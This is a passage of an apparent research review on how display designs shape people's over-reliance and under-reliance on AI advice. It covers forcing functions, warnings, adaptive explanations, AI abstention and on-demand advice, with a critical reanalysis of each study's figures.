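- Wait: participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

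Each participant answered 12 scored questions with each of two designs, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12. These are the results for the first step, finding the main carbohydrate source:

| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: participant correct | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: participant followed it | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: participant made another mistake | – | 27% | 26% |
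| All questions: participant correct | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI right: participant correct (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The last row follows by arithmetic from the others and the AI's 75% accuracy, so it is only approximate.

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance on this step, but it recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. People without any AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong. On those meals, participants got the complete decision, including the replacement, right 3% of the time with plain explanations, 9% with forcing and 18% without AI. Forcing did not improve accuracy over all questions, and people seem to have lost nearly as much where the AI was right as they gained where it was wrong.

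The result is also a weaker argument against user control than it first appears, because the on-demand button was one of the forcing designs. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that a compulsory wait or a compulsory first answer works better than a button. It could easily have missed a difference, though, because only about 44 people used each design and each person saw only three wrong suggestions. The button is a compromise between the two positions, since the designer hides the advice at first and the user decides whether to reveal it.

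#### Liking the wrong display

When the AI was wrong, participants who trusted it more and were keener to use it did worse. Participants who found the task harder were better at finding the carbohydrate source. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between designs people like and designs that protect them from errors.

This is plausible, but their averages only weakly support it. On five-point scales, trust averaged 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 with plain explanations, and willingness to use the system averaged 3.62 and 3.78. Neither difference was significant. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, though not more difficult. The correlations may therefore mostly reflect differences between people. Someone who trusts any AI will accept its errors and also give it a good rating. That would still be a problem for user control, because the people who most need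 a different display would be the least likely to ask for one.

The researchers also split the participants into two halves by their scores on a short questionnaire about how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct decisions from 2% to 11% in the upper half. The share in the lower half rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. So forcing may widen the gap between people who like to think hard and people who don't. The gap looks smaller on the first step alone, where the upper half improved from 8% to 29% and the lower half from 9% to 26%.

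The half of participants who enjoy effortful thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than plain explanations. The other half had no clear preference. A designer who followed users' preferences would have removed forcing for the group that benefited more from it.

### Warnings, highlights and hints

With chatbots, the designer can also change the text of the advice. Bo and colleagues asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jelly beans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that it was right half the time on the logic questions.

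One group saw ordinary advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw red highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. A fourth saw an argument for an answer that never stated the answer itself, so that they had to work it out. On the logic questions, people who disagreed with the advice at first then switched to it at these rates:

| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Difference |
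|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Both highlighting and leaving the answer unstated made people follow wrong advice less often, but people also seem to have followed right advice less often. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between the two, which is a surprisingly good result for a single sentence that took little extra time to read. However, this result comes from only two logic questions, and none of the changes improved the balance in the jar task. There, leaving out the final number made people less likely to move towards unhelpful advice (57% instead of 85%) but also less likely to move towards helpful advice (67% instead of 91%).

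Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that appears under every answer. Participants rated all three altered versions as less helpful than ordinary advice. Given the choice, many would probably have turned the reminder off, including on the questions where it helped.

All of these participants answered once before they saw the advice, so the table shows the effects of a warning on people who had already thought about the question. Someone who asks a chatbot straight away might react differently.

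### Forcing in writing tasks

People have more to check in a piece of writing than in a single answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up meeting minutes. For each task, participants saw the AI's plan and the draft it wrote from it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step.

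Before giving their final feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. Participants counted as over-relying if they accepted the flawed work.

Over-reliance was significantly lower with the assumption exercise than with the what-if exercise, which had the highest over-reliance of all the conditions. The assumption exercise had the lowest, but neither exercise differed significantly from having no exercise. The comparison therefore shows that the type of exercise matters, but not that requiring one is better than requiring none. Participants rated the combination of both exercises as the most helpful, although it did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

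A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. The odds of an accurate judgement were less than half as high with the assumption exercise as with no exercise (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). But this analysis reverses the order of all four groups. It also shows people judging the flawed work more accurately than the sound work, while the raw figures show the opposite. The simplest explanation is that the statistical model was predicting mistakes instead of correct judgements. If so, the second analysis would be good evidence for the assumption exercise, but the two analyses conflict as published.

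Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, found a problem that can't arise when people choose from a list. In their experiment, 34 people at a large company wrote answers to questions about staff benefits and travel rules. They had a reference document and an AI's suggested reply. Half of the suggestions were hallucinations, meaning plausible replies that the document did not support. Half of the tasks also included a form of forcing. Depending on their group, participants wrote their own answer first, read the document first, or saw highlighting on the sentences most similar to the AI's reply.

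Requiring people to write their own answer first improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from hallucinations. People who had already written a correct answer often added the AI's text to the end of it, even when the two conflicted. Writing an answer first protects people less if they can keep that answer and also accept the AI's wrong advice.

### Matching the display to the user's trust

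The forcing designs so far treat every case alike. A system could instead intervene only when the user seems likely to make a mistake, much as adaptive automation does.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, used the person's trust as the trigger. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, 30 cases each. Participants gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again. Then they learned which answers had been right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

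Doctors' trust in the AI from earlier cases affected what they did in the next one. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. They rated their trust before seeing the next patient, so the ratings could not reflect anything about that patient.

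The researchers then adapted the display. If trust was below 5, the AI added a short explanation supporting its answer. If trust was above 8, it added reasons why its answer might be wrong. They tested this with groups of 30 laypeople or 20 doctors, using a simulated AI that was right about two-thirds of the time or slightly more. In low-trust cases, the supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13–31% and raised accuracy by 10–19%. In high-trust cases, the opposing reasons reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and raised accuracy by 8–20%.

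Showing the same explanations on every case worked less well, and always showing supporting explanations even lowered the doctors' accuracy. This favors a system that adapts, since it suggests the same information can help at one moment and harm at another. But Srinivasan and Thomason did not compare their system with letting people open the explanations themselves.

The researchers also tested pauses with the science questions. Making people wait ten seconds after seeing the advice reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but showing a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low. In a further test with a real language model, adapting the explanations raised accuracy in the low-trust and high-trust cases from 58.4% to 67.8%.

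One weakness of these comparisons is that the low-trust cases in the two groups may differ, because an explanation can change how much someone trusts the AI afterwards. When the researchers combined both kinds of explanation and counted every case in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, the adaptive group still had the highest accuracy. That comparison is fairer, though the groups were small.

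A bigger obstacle to using this in practice is that people reported their trust after every case, which few users of a real system would want to do. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the history of answers and outcomes instead. None of their methods scored above 0.5 at detecting high or low trust, on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed cases and false alarms. Participants also got immediate feedback on every answer, which doctors and investors rarely get.

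### An AI that sometimes withholds its advice

A system can also decide to give no advice on a case. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to this. The 455 participants each made eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest or pay off debt. Every decision had two good options and two or three poor ones, and whenever the AI gave advice, it recommended a good one.

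One group received AI advice on every decision. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw the message "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's advice.

The effect depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the roughly 30% who considered themselves most knowledgeable about finance, acceptance was 38.2% with constant advice and 53.3% with selective advice. Among the others, it was 73.4% and 68.1%, a decrease that was not significant. The accuracy of people's first answers did not predict how they reacted.

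Selective advice seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest. When they had first picked a poor option, their acceptance of constant advice fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the experiment, while their acceptance of selective advice rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. The experts also found the task less mentally tiring with selective advice. Wolczynski and colleagues think this explains the effect, but they estimate that the lighter mental burden accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points.

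The AI in this experiment was never wrong, so the results can't show whether withholding advice reduces over-reliance. It also withheld advice at random, regardless of what participants believed. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a system can pick the right cases for withholding advice.

Withholding advice can also deprive people of good advice. With selective advice, people received it on six of the eight decisions. If the final acceptance rates had held throughout, the self-rated experts would have accepted advice on 40% of all decisions, against 38% with constant advice, because their greater willingness to listen would have roughly offset the missing advice. For everyone else, the figure would have dropped from 73% to 51%. The system would do better than this only if the advice it withheld were mostly wrong, and the same is true for a user who leaves advice unopened.

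### When forcing costs more than it saves

In Buçinca and colleagues' study, whether forcing helps overall depends on the AI's accuracy. On the first step of the task, forcing raised people's accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. With an AI that is right on 75% of meals, these effects nearly cancel out. If the AI had been right on 90% of meals and people had behaved the same way, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. The break-even point is an AI accuracy of just under 80%. These numbers come from rounded averages and a task about food, so they are only a rough guide. A hospital might also accept more small errors to avoid a few dangerous ones.

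Forcing may also lead users to abandon the AI. Buçinca and colleagues expect people to resist systems that are harder to use. In their experiment, giving up the AI would have lowered a person's accuracy from about 57% to 42%, a much larger loss than any gain from forcing. Experiments like these probably underestimate the problem because participants, unlike customers, are paid to take part.

The completion numbers in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues weakly suggest that the effort of the exercises did not make people drop out. They assigned participants to the four groups in turn, and 60 finished without an exercise, 45 with the assumption exercise, 50 with the what-if exercise and 59 with both. More people apparently dropped out of the two groups with a single exercise, but the group with both exercises lost hardly any more people than the group with none. Still, the people who completed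 the assumption exercise may have been unusually patient, which could explain part of their low over-reliance.

The obvious remedy is to force people to think only where it is likely to help. Buçinca and colleagues suggest predicting this from the AI's uncertainty and from how much the user enjoys effortful thinking. The prediction doesn't have to be very good. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a warning signal flags half of its 10 errors and a tenth of its right answers. Forcing people to think only on those 14 cases would add about 0.95 right answers where the AI is wrong and lose about 0.45 where it is right. The net gain would be about half a right answer, compared with a net loss of 2.6 from forcing on every case.

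But a signal that is no better than chance would make things slightly worse, and the system may not have a better one. If it could detect its errors, it could correct them. In practice it would have to rely on the AI's confidence, which helps only if the AI is less confident when it makes mistakes. Errors made with high confidence would get no extra check, and users are probably most likely to accept those.

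## Does asking for AI advice lead to better use of it than seeing it by default?

The case for on-demand advice depends on whether people ask for it at the right moments, but few experiments have compared it directly with advice shown by default. Buçinca and colleagues tested a button for requesting advice but reported its results combined with those of other designs, as Kokje and colleagues point out.

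### Asking for the verdict

The face-matching experiment with the verdict key does compare asking for advice with seeing it by default. Each of the 80 participants judged 160 pairs of faces, half with the AI's verdict always on the screen and half with a key to request it. They got no feedback, and the best 10% earned a bonus. Participants pressed the key on 26.5% of the pairs where they had it.

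Overall accuracy was about the same with the key as without it (p = 0.255). When the AI was right, people did slightly worse with the key (p = 0.049). When it was wrong, they seemed to do better, but not significantly so. Kokje and colleagues report these effects as odds. For a typical person and a typical face pair, they translate into roughly these shares of correct answers:

| | Verdict always shown | Key (all pairs) | Key pressed | Key not pressed |
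|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 95% | 97% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 70% | 77% | 62% | 81% |

With the key, people lost less than one point when the AI was right and gained about seven when it was wrong. But the AI was right on 92.5% of pairs, so the two effects almost canceled out.

The gain is about as well supported as the loss, with a p-value of 0.06 by a rough calculation from the published figures, against 0.049 for the loss. The evidence that the key's effect depended on whether the AI was right is stronger (p = 0.014). So the key probably made people follow the AI a little less overall, with a larger drop when the AI was wrong. If so, discrimination rose from about 66 to 72 points.

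This modestly supports user control. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate AI, the key would raise overall accuracy once the AI was right on fewer than about 91% of pairs. But they might not, since Kokje and colleagues cite earlier face-matching research in which people relied less on a less accurate AI even when nobody told them its accuracy.

The results for wrong verdicts also come from only 12 of the 160 face pairs (7.5%). Both displays used the same pairs, so the pairs' difficulty can't explain the difference between the displays. But another AI might make mistakes that are easier or harder to spot.

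People skipped almost three-quarters of a very accurate AI's verdicts and lost little, apparently because most of the verdicts they skipped would have added nothing to what they already knew. Even if they skipped every wrong verdict, they must also have skipped at least 71% of the right ones. But on the pairs where they skipped a right verdict, they still gave the right answer about 94% of the time.

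People agreed more with verdicts they had asked for, mainly on pairs where the AI was right. Kokje and colleagues think people pressed the key when they were undecided, which is plausible, but nobody asked participants how sure they were beforehand. Asking for advice might itself make people more willing to accept it. The regression can't separate these explanations, because it adjusts for how hard a pair is on average but not for how unsure a particular person was about it.

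### Asking for the similarity score

In the experiment on similarity scores, 77 people saw the score by default in one condition and by pressing a key in the other. They knew the threshold for a match was 60%, so they would have known from a score of 62% that the decision was close.

They asked for the score on only 12.6% of pairs. They were more likely to ask when the verdict was wrong (19.9%) than when it was right (12.0%), which suggests they could sometimes notice suspicious verdicts. But wrong verdicts were so rare that about 88% of the scores they asked for were for correct verdicts.

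People followed the verdict less after opening a score. On pairs where the verdict was right, they were also less accurate than when the score appeared by default (p = 0.014). On pairs where the verdict was wrong, average accuracy was highest when they had opened the score, but the difference was not significant. Accuracy did not differ between the conditions as a whole.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that seeing the score did not remove people's existing doubts about the verdict. This may be because a score of 71% gives someone who thinks two noses look different no reason to think otherwise. Written explanations may work differently. Kokje and colleagues cite an object-classification experiment in which people who asked for explanations followed the AI more, which reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance.

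The paper also compares the two experiments and calls similarity scores "actually detrimental", because people did better with the verdict alone, particularly when they had asked for it. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiments had different participants, and undecided people would be expected to do better than doubters regardless of the score's effect.

### Advice only when the person and the AI disagree

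In Kokje and colleagues' last experiment, participants couldn't choose whether to see the AI's verdict. The 86 participants judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with the verdict always visible, and 40 where they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer. In that last condition, they could then change their answer, and they knew that a contradiction didn't necessarily mean they were wrong.

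People did better in both conditions with AI than without it. The two AI conditions did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they led to different errors. The published shares imply these figures:

| | Verdict always shown | Verdict shown on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Follow rate, AI right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Follow rate, AI wrong | 28.3% | 37.6% |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Showing the verdict only on disagreement therefore reduced under-reliance and increased over-reliance. It was also the only display in the three experiments where people were more accurate on average than the AI alone, though by less than a point.

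The warnings worked well overall. Participants' first answers were right on about 88% of pairs. The AI was right in 338 of the about 530 warnings they received. Participants switched to its answer in 200 of those 338 cases (59%), but in only 31 of the 192 cases where it was wrong (16%). So they told good advice from bad much better than the people who judged hotel reviews in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment.

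However, a person whose wrong first answer matched a wrong verdict got no warning. This happened on about 66 pairs, a quarter of those the AI got wrong. People also knew they would see the verdict only if it contradicted them, so they could take the lack of a warning as a sign that the AI agreed.

Kokje and colleagues think these 66 pairs explain why people did worse on wrong verdicts in the warning condition. When they leave the pairs out, that condition does better than the default display. But the comparison is unfair because it removes people's own mistakes from only one condition. With the verdict always visible, people agreed with wrong verdicts on 28.3% of pairs. In the warning condition, 25.6% of first answers matched the wrong verdict before anyone had seen it. So the default display seems to have misled people very little, and most of the apparent over-reliance seems to have come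 from pairs that were hard for both people and the AI. The extra errors in the warning condition came mainly from the 31 right answers that people gave up after a warning. Another possible explanation for the 25.6% is that people answered more carelessly at first because they knew they might get another chance.

After each warning, participants also rated their confidence in their final decision. Compared with when they made a mistake, they were more confident when they rightly rejected the AI's verdict, but not when they rightly accepted it. People who have already given an answer may follow good advice without being convinced by it.

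### The delay and the option to skip

Having to press a key to see the advice both delays it and lets people skip it. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports two experiments that partly separate these effects. In each experiment, 20 people without medical training looked for cancers in mammograms. Each condition had 1,000 images, 100 of which contained a cancer that Kunar had pasted in.

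Red boxes simulated the output of detection software. Of the 100 images with cancer, 60 had a box marking the cancer, 20 had a box in the wrong place, and 20 had no box. A quarter of the 900 healthy images had a box. The simulated software was wrong on 265 of the 1,000 images, so this experiment gives much more evidence about wrong advice than the face-matching experiments do.

In one experiment, the AI's boxes appeared either automatically or on demand. On demand, people first said whether they saw a cancer, then chose whether to view the boxes and answer again. They viewed the boxes for 34% of images. They missed more cancers than with automatic boxes (32% against 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). Their overall ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue was practically the same either way.

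This pattern suggests that people simply reported cancer less often when they had to ask for the boxes, although Kunar's statistical measure of that tendency indicates the opposite. When a box marked healthy tissue, people who had asked to see it also raised more false alarms than people who saw such boxes automatically (p = 0.02). As with the face verdicts, they may have asked because they were already unsure.

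In the other experiment, people could not skip the boxes. They answered first, then saw the boxes and answered again. They missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the boxes appeared automatically from the start, and false alarms did not differ significantly. However, the delay led people to miss more of the cancers that the software had correctly marked (11% against 6%).

So the delay seems to have helped, but letting people skip the boxes seems to have done harm. People missed significantly fewer cancers when they had to look at the boxes after answering than when they could choose whether to look (21% against 32%), with no significant difference in false alarms. However, these results come from separate experiments with different instructions. Many people in the on-demand experiment had answered in less than a fifth of a second, so Kunar encouraged participants in the later one to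 take more time. Miss rates with automatic boxes were still similar in the two experiments, so the extra time is less likely to explain the whole difference.

Kunar's results conflict with those of Hupse and colleagues, whose trained readers improved with marks on request but not with automatic prompts. Kunar suggests that how common cancers are in the test cases matters, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Cancers were present in 40% of Hupse and colleagues' cases and 10% of Kunar's, compared with fewer than 1% of real screening cases. But the studies also differed in the readers' training, and Hupse and colleagues' marks came with a suspiciousness score. Neither study shows how often radiologists today would ask a modern AI for help.

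### An answer within reach

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides evidence that the most important factor is whether an answer is available at all. This differs from both sides of the debate, which agree that it matters who decides when advice appears.

In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. People could always decline to answer. Some had no AI, and others could see replies from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got such questions wrong almost every time. The researchers chose it over stronger models, which answered many of the questions correctly, so that people who followed its advice would be clearly worse off.

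In the first two experiments, 36% and 44% of responses without AI were "I don't know" or something similar. When people could ask the AI, the figures fell to 6% and 3%. In a later experiment, confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 averaged 30 without AI and 76 with it, although people with AI gave far fewer right answers.

Two of the experiments bear on user control. In Study 3, people saw the AI's reply only if they asked for it. In Study 4, it appeared automatically. Both studies also had versions with stakes, in which a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing. The results were:

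| | "I don't know": no AI | "I don't know": with AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Automatic, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| On request, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Having to ask for the AI's reply made almost no difference. Access to AI reduced "I don't know" responses by 30 to 33 points in every row. People were slightly more accurate when they had to ask, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

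Under the payment rule, people with money at stake would have lost more with access to the AI than without it. Over the six questions, those without AI would have lost about 3 cents on average, those who could ask for the AI's reply about 36 cents, and those who saw it automatically about 39 cents. Anyone who answered "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing.

Without stakes, people seem to have copied the AI almost completely. The researchers drew the AI's replies from a fixed set of 18, two of which were right or nearly right by their own list of acceptable answers (a green turtle and a mostly white football kit). Someone who copied every reply would have got up to 11% of the questions right, which is about what people got.

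Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether following advice is sensible depends on what a person has reason to believe about it. Someone who is used to AI systems answering such questions correctly has some reason to trust another one. It is still worrying that people in the experiments didn't recognise this advice as bad.

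### How far the third view holds

The similarity between the two displays is less surprising given how often people asked for the AI's reply. In Study 3 without stakes, they requested it on an average of 5.27 of the six questions (88%), compared with 4.53 (76%) with stakes. In both studies, most people therefore saw nearly the same information with either display. They used the AI much less selectively than the people who matched faces or searched mammograms.

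This also makes it hard to tell whether having an AI answer available affected people who didn't request it. Without stakes, people did not ask the AI on about 12% of questions. They said "I don't know" on at most 14% of those, compared with 32% of all questions in the group without AI. People probably skipped the AI mostly on questions they thought they could answer, which could explain the difference. But having an AI available might also make people more willing to answer even when they don't consult it.

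The difference in request rates probably reflects how much people needed help. Participants could match most faces correctly on their own, but even those who tried to answer a film question without AI were right only about 40% of the time. If people open nearly all the advice when they need it and mostly skip it when it would add little, showing it on request or by default will lead to similar decisions. In the mammogram experiment, however, people left two-thirds of the boxes unopened and missed more cancers as a result.

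The comparison between Studies 3 and 4 has other weaknesses. Marcoccia and colleagues randomly assigned people to conditions within each study, but not between the two. Even nominally identical groups can differ, and two such groups in the first two experiments had "I don't know" response rates of 36% and 44%. The published figures are also compatible with the displays differing by around ten points in how much AI access reduced "I don't know" responses, though that difference would still be much smaller than the effect of having the AI at all.

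All the questions were about obscure film details, and people might be more cautious about a medical symptom or a contract. Because the advice was almost always wrong, the experiments couldn't measure under-reliance.

### What stakes change

The stakes had a clearer effect than the display. When people had AI, stakes raised accuracy by about 5 points in Study 3 and 7 points in Study 4. They also made people say "I don't know" about 6 points more often in both studies. Without AI, stakes did not improve accuracy in either study.

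In Study 3, accuracy could have improved partly because people asked the AI less often. But in Study 4 they couldn't avoid its replies, and accuracy rose by at least as much. So the stakes probably helped mainly by making people more willing to reject the AI's answer after seeing it. This weakens the idea that people need control over the display to protect themselves from wrong advice, since they seem to benefit more from a reason to check it. Even with stakes, though, people with AI were far less accurate than people without it.

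It is less clear why people asked for advice less often when mistakes were penalized. If they had believed that the AI was usually right, the penalty should have given them more reason to consult it. Perhaps some were suspicious of it but had been happy to use it when there was no penalty. In *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) have registered a trial in which they expect people to pay more for access to AI as the penalty for wrong answers increases. That could well happen if people expect the AI to be accurate, even though the penalty in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments reduced requests.

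### A trial that could settle it

A better test would randomly assign people to see AI advice either on request or by default, and to an AI that is right in, say, either 70% or 95% of cases. Comparing whole groups would show whether the possible advantage of the face-matching key grows when the AI makes more mistakes, or disappears because people adjust to them.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 160 trainee teachers to judge classroom scenarios either before or after seeing an AI's recommendation. Each person saw six good recommendations and six misleading ones. With misleading advice, the odds of a correct answer were 1.9 times as high for people who judged first. With good advice, there was no significant difference, but the results don't rule out a substantial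 loss from judging first. The trial is only a partial model for studying this question, because it varied only the order and gave nobody a choice about whether to see the advice. But it shows that researchers can collect plenty of evidence about responses to wrong advice while still measuring responses to right advice.

The number of wrong AI verdicts matters most. Suppose people follow 30% of wrong verdicts with the default display and 25% with the on-demand one. Researchers would need about 1,250 wrong verdicts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, even if every answer were independent. The face-matching experiment with the verdict key had 480 per condition. With an AI that is right 95% of the time and 100 cases per person, each group would need at least 250 people. The wrong verdicts should also cover many different cases, not just a dozen face pairs.

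Two additions would help explain the result. A third group could always receive the advice after a short delay, which would separate the effect of waiting for advice from the effect of being able to skip it. In the on-demand group, the system could also refuse a random tenth of requests. Comparing outcomes for refused and granted requests would show how much the advice helps or harms people when they ask for it.

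## Can users tell when they need more information?

The right time to open an on-demand display depends on what it hides. Opening AI advice helps when the AI is right and the user would otherwise be wrong. Users open information for checking the advice after they have seen the advice itself, so this information helps mainly when the AI is wrong and they are about to follow it.

These decisions take different skills. People can open advice at the right time only if they know where their own judgment is reliable, as in the example of the radiologist and the surgical scars. Opening a confidence score or a second opinion at the right time requires them to doubt a particular verdict.

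### Noticing that a case is hard

In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) built a task in which it is clear when people should ask for advice. The 162 students judged whether dots on a screen were drifting left or right. Half of the trials were easy, and students got about 95% of them right. The rest were so hard that students who practised them first got 53% right, barely better than guessing. In the main task, students could press a key and wait one second for an algorithm's recommendation. They knew the algorithm was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard trials, so the best strategy was to ask on every hard trial and never on an easy one.

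Students asked for the algorithm's advice on 8% of the easy trials and on 30% to 40% of the hard ones, depending on their training. So they could tell easy trials from hard ones, but they asked too rarely. They got 61% of the hard trials right, and would have got 70% right if they had always asked for the advice and followed it.

Students had some skill in deciding when to ask for help, but little in judging whether the recommendation was right. After asking on a hard trial, they agreed with the recommendation at least 83% of the time on average, whether it was right or wrong.

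This was a favourable test because the trials were either very easy or nearly impossible, and students knew exactly how accurate the algorithm was. In real work, a hard case can look easy, for example when a rare disease resembles a common one.

### Noticing that the AI is wrong

The most detailed evidence on information that helps users check an AI's output comes from *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024). Online workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI gave a verdict on each review and was right on 15. Some participants also saw a second opinion from another worker, which could help them check the AI's verdict.

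The researchers collected these opinions from 34 workers who had judged the reviews without the AI. They used the opinions of the three who agreed with the AI most often (77% of the time), three who agreed with it about half the time, and the three who agreed with it least often (30%).

In the first experiment, 428 people saw either no second opinions or one on every review. All three kinds of second opinion reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, without significantly changing accuracy. Opinions from the high-agreement workers reduced over-reliance by about 12 points and increased under-reliance by about 6. With an AI that is right on 75% of reviews, those changes would lower accuracy by about 1.6 points. They would raise accuracy only if the AI were right on fewer than about 66% of reviews.

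People seem to have reacted to the disagreement itself without working out who was right. When a high-agreement worker contradicted the AI, participants' odds of following the AI were about 70% lower than without second opinions, whether the AI was right or wrong.

The workers' opinions were also often wrong. The published agreement rates imply that high-agreement workers were right on 72% of reviews and low-agreement workers on only 42%, which is worse than chance. Even when a high-agreement worker contradicted the AI, the AI was right 57% of the time. A participant with no view of their own should therefore have stayed with the AI, and a contradiction was useful mostly as a reason to reread the review.

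In the second experiment, with 516 people, telling some participants that the second opinions came from another AI made no significant difference. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, and accuracy in two of them was significantly lower than in the group that saw none.

#### Second opinions on request

Lu and colleagues suspected that the harm came from second opinions on reviews where the AI was right. If people could request opinions only when they doubted the AI, they might avoid much of it. The third experiment tested this with 336 people. One group had no second opinions. The other two had a button that revealed one, which came from high-agreement workers in one group and low-agreement workers in the other.

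Under-reliance was still significantly higher in both groups with the button than in the group without second opinions. Over-reliance and accuracy did not differ significantly. Only 34% of people in the high-agreement group and 39% in the low-agreement group ever pressed the button.

The more encouraging result comes from the 31 people in the high-agreement group who pressed the button at least once. Lu and colleagues could not compare them directly with everyone in the control group, because people who ask may differ from people who don't. Those who asked had less education, for example, and knew less about programming. So the researchers used propensity score matching. They built a statistical model that used people's age, gender, education and other answers to predict which of the two groups they belonged to, then paired each of the 31 with the control participant whose predicted probability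 was closest.

The 31 people followed 47% of the AI's wrong verdicts, while their matches followed 61% (p = 0.009). Under-reliance did not rise significantly, and the published accuracy figures (73% and 69%) imply that it was about 20% in both groups. Among the 44 people who asked for opinions from low-agreement workers, over-reliance also fell, but under-reliance rose.

This is much weaker evidence than the comparison of whole groups. Matching can balance only what the researchers measured, and they did not measure how suspicious people were of the AI or how carefully they read. A careful reader might press the button more and also catch more of the AI's errors even without it. The control group had no button, so there is no way to tell which of its members would have pressed it. Lu and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Their test also seems to treat each person's decisions as independent,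 which makes the p-value too small.

The subgroup result is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the result for the whole group. If under-reliance rose overall but not among the people who asked for a second opinion, the increase must have come mostly from people who never saw one. Perhaps the button itself made them doubt the AI, or perhaps the groups differed by chance. Either way, it would be premature to conclude that asking for second opinions reduces over-reliance without increasing under-reliance.

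### How selective the requests were

The 31 people requested a second opinion on 50.6% of the reviews where the AI was wrong and on 46.5% of those where it was right. One way to judge this difference is signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two kinds of cases apart from how readily they respond. Someone who presses the button on nearly every review will press it on most of the AI's errors, but that doesn't show any ability to spot them. The usual measure of that ability is

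sensitivity = *z*(request rate when the AI is wrong) − *z*(request rate when the AI is right).

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A sensitivity of zero means people ask just as often when the AI is right as when it is wrong.

For these 31 people, the sensitivity is 0.02 − (−0.09), or about 0.10. Given one right and one wrong AI verdict, someone with this sensitivity would pick out the wrong one about 53% of the time. About 27% of their requests were for reviews where the AI was wrong, compared with 25% if they had pressed the button at random.

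The same calculation works for the similarity scores in the face-matching task, and for the dots if hard trials take the place of wrong verdicts:

| | Request rate where help was more useful | Request rate elsewhere | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, high-agreement opinions | 50.6% (AI wrong) | 46.5% (AI right) | 0.10 |
| Lu and colleagues, low-agreement opinions | 43.1% (AI wrong) | 37.5% (AI right) | 0.15 |
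| Kokje and colleagues, similarity scores | 19.9% (AI wrong) | 12.0% (AI right) | 0.33 |
| Liang and colleagues, no practice on hard trials | 30% (hard) | 8% (easy) | 0.88 |
| Liang and colleagues, practice on hard trials | 40% (hard) | 8% (easy) | 1.15 |

People seem much better at noticing that a task is hard for them than at noticing an AI's mistakes. The figures are rough because they come from average request rates and because the gap between easy and hard dots was unusually large. The figures for second opinions also leave out everyone who never asked for one, and including them would lower the 0.10 to about 0.06. Lu and colleagues' own test of whether people asked more often when the AI was wrong was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

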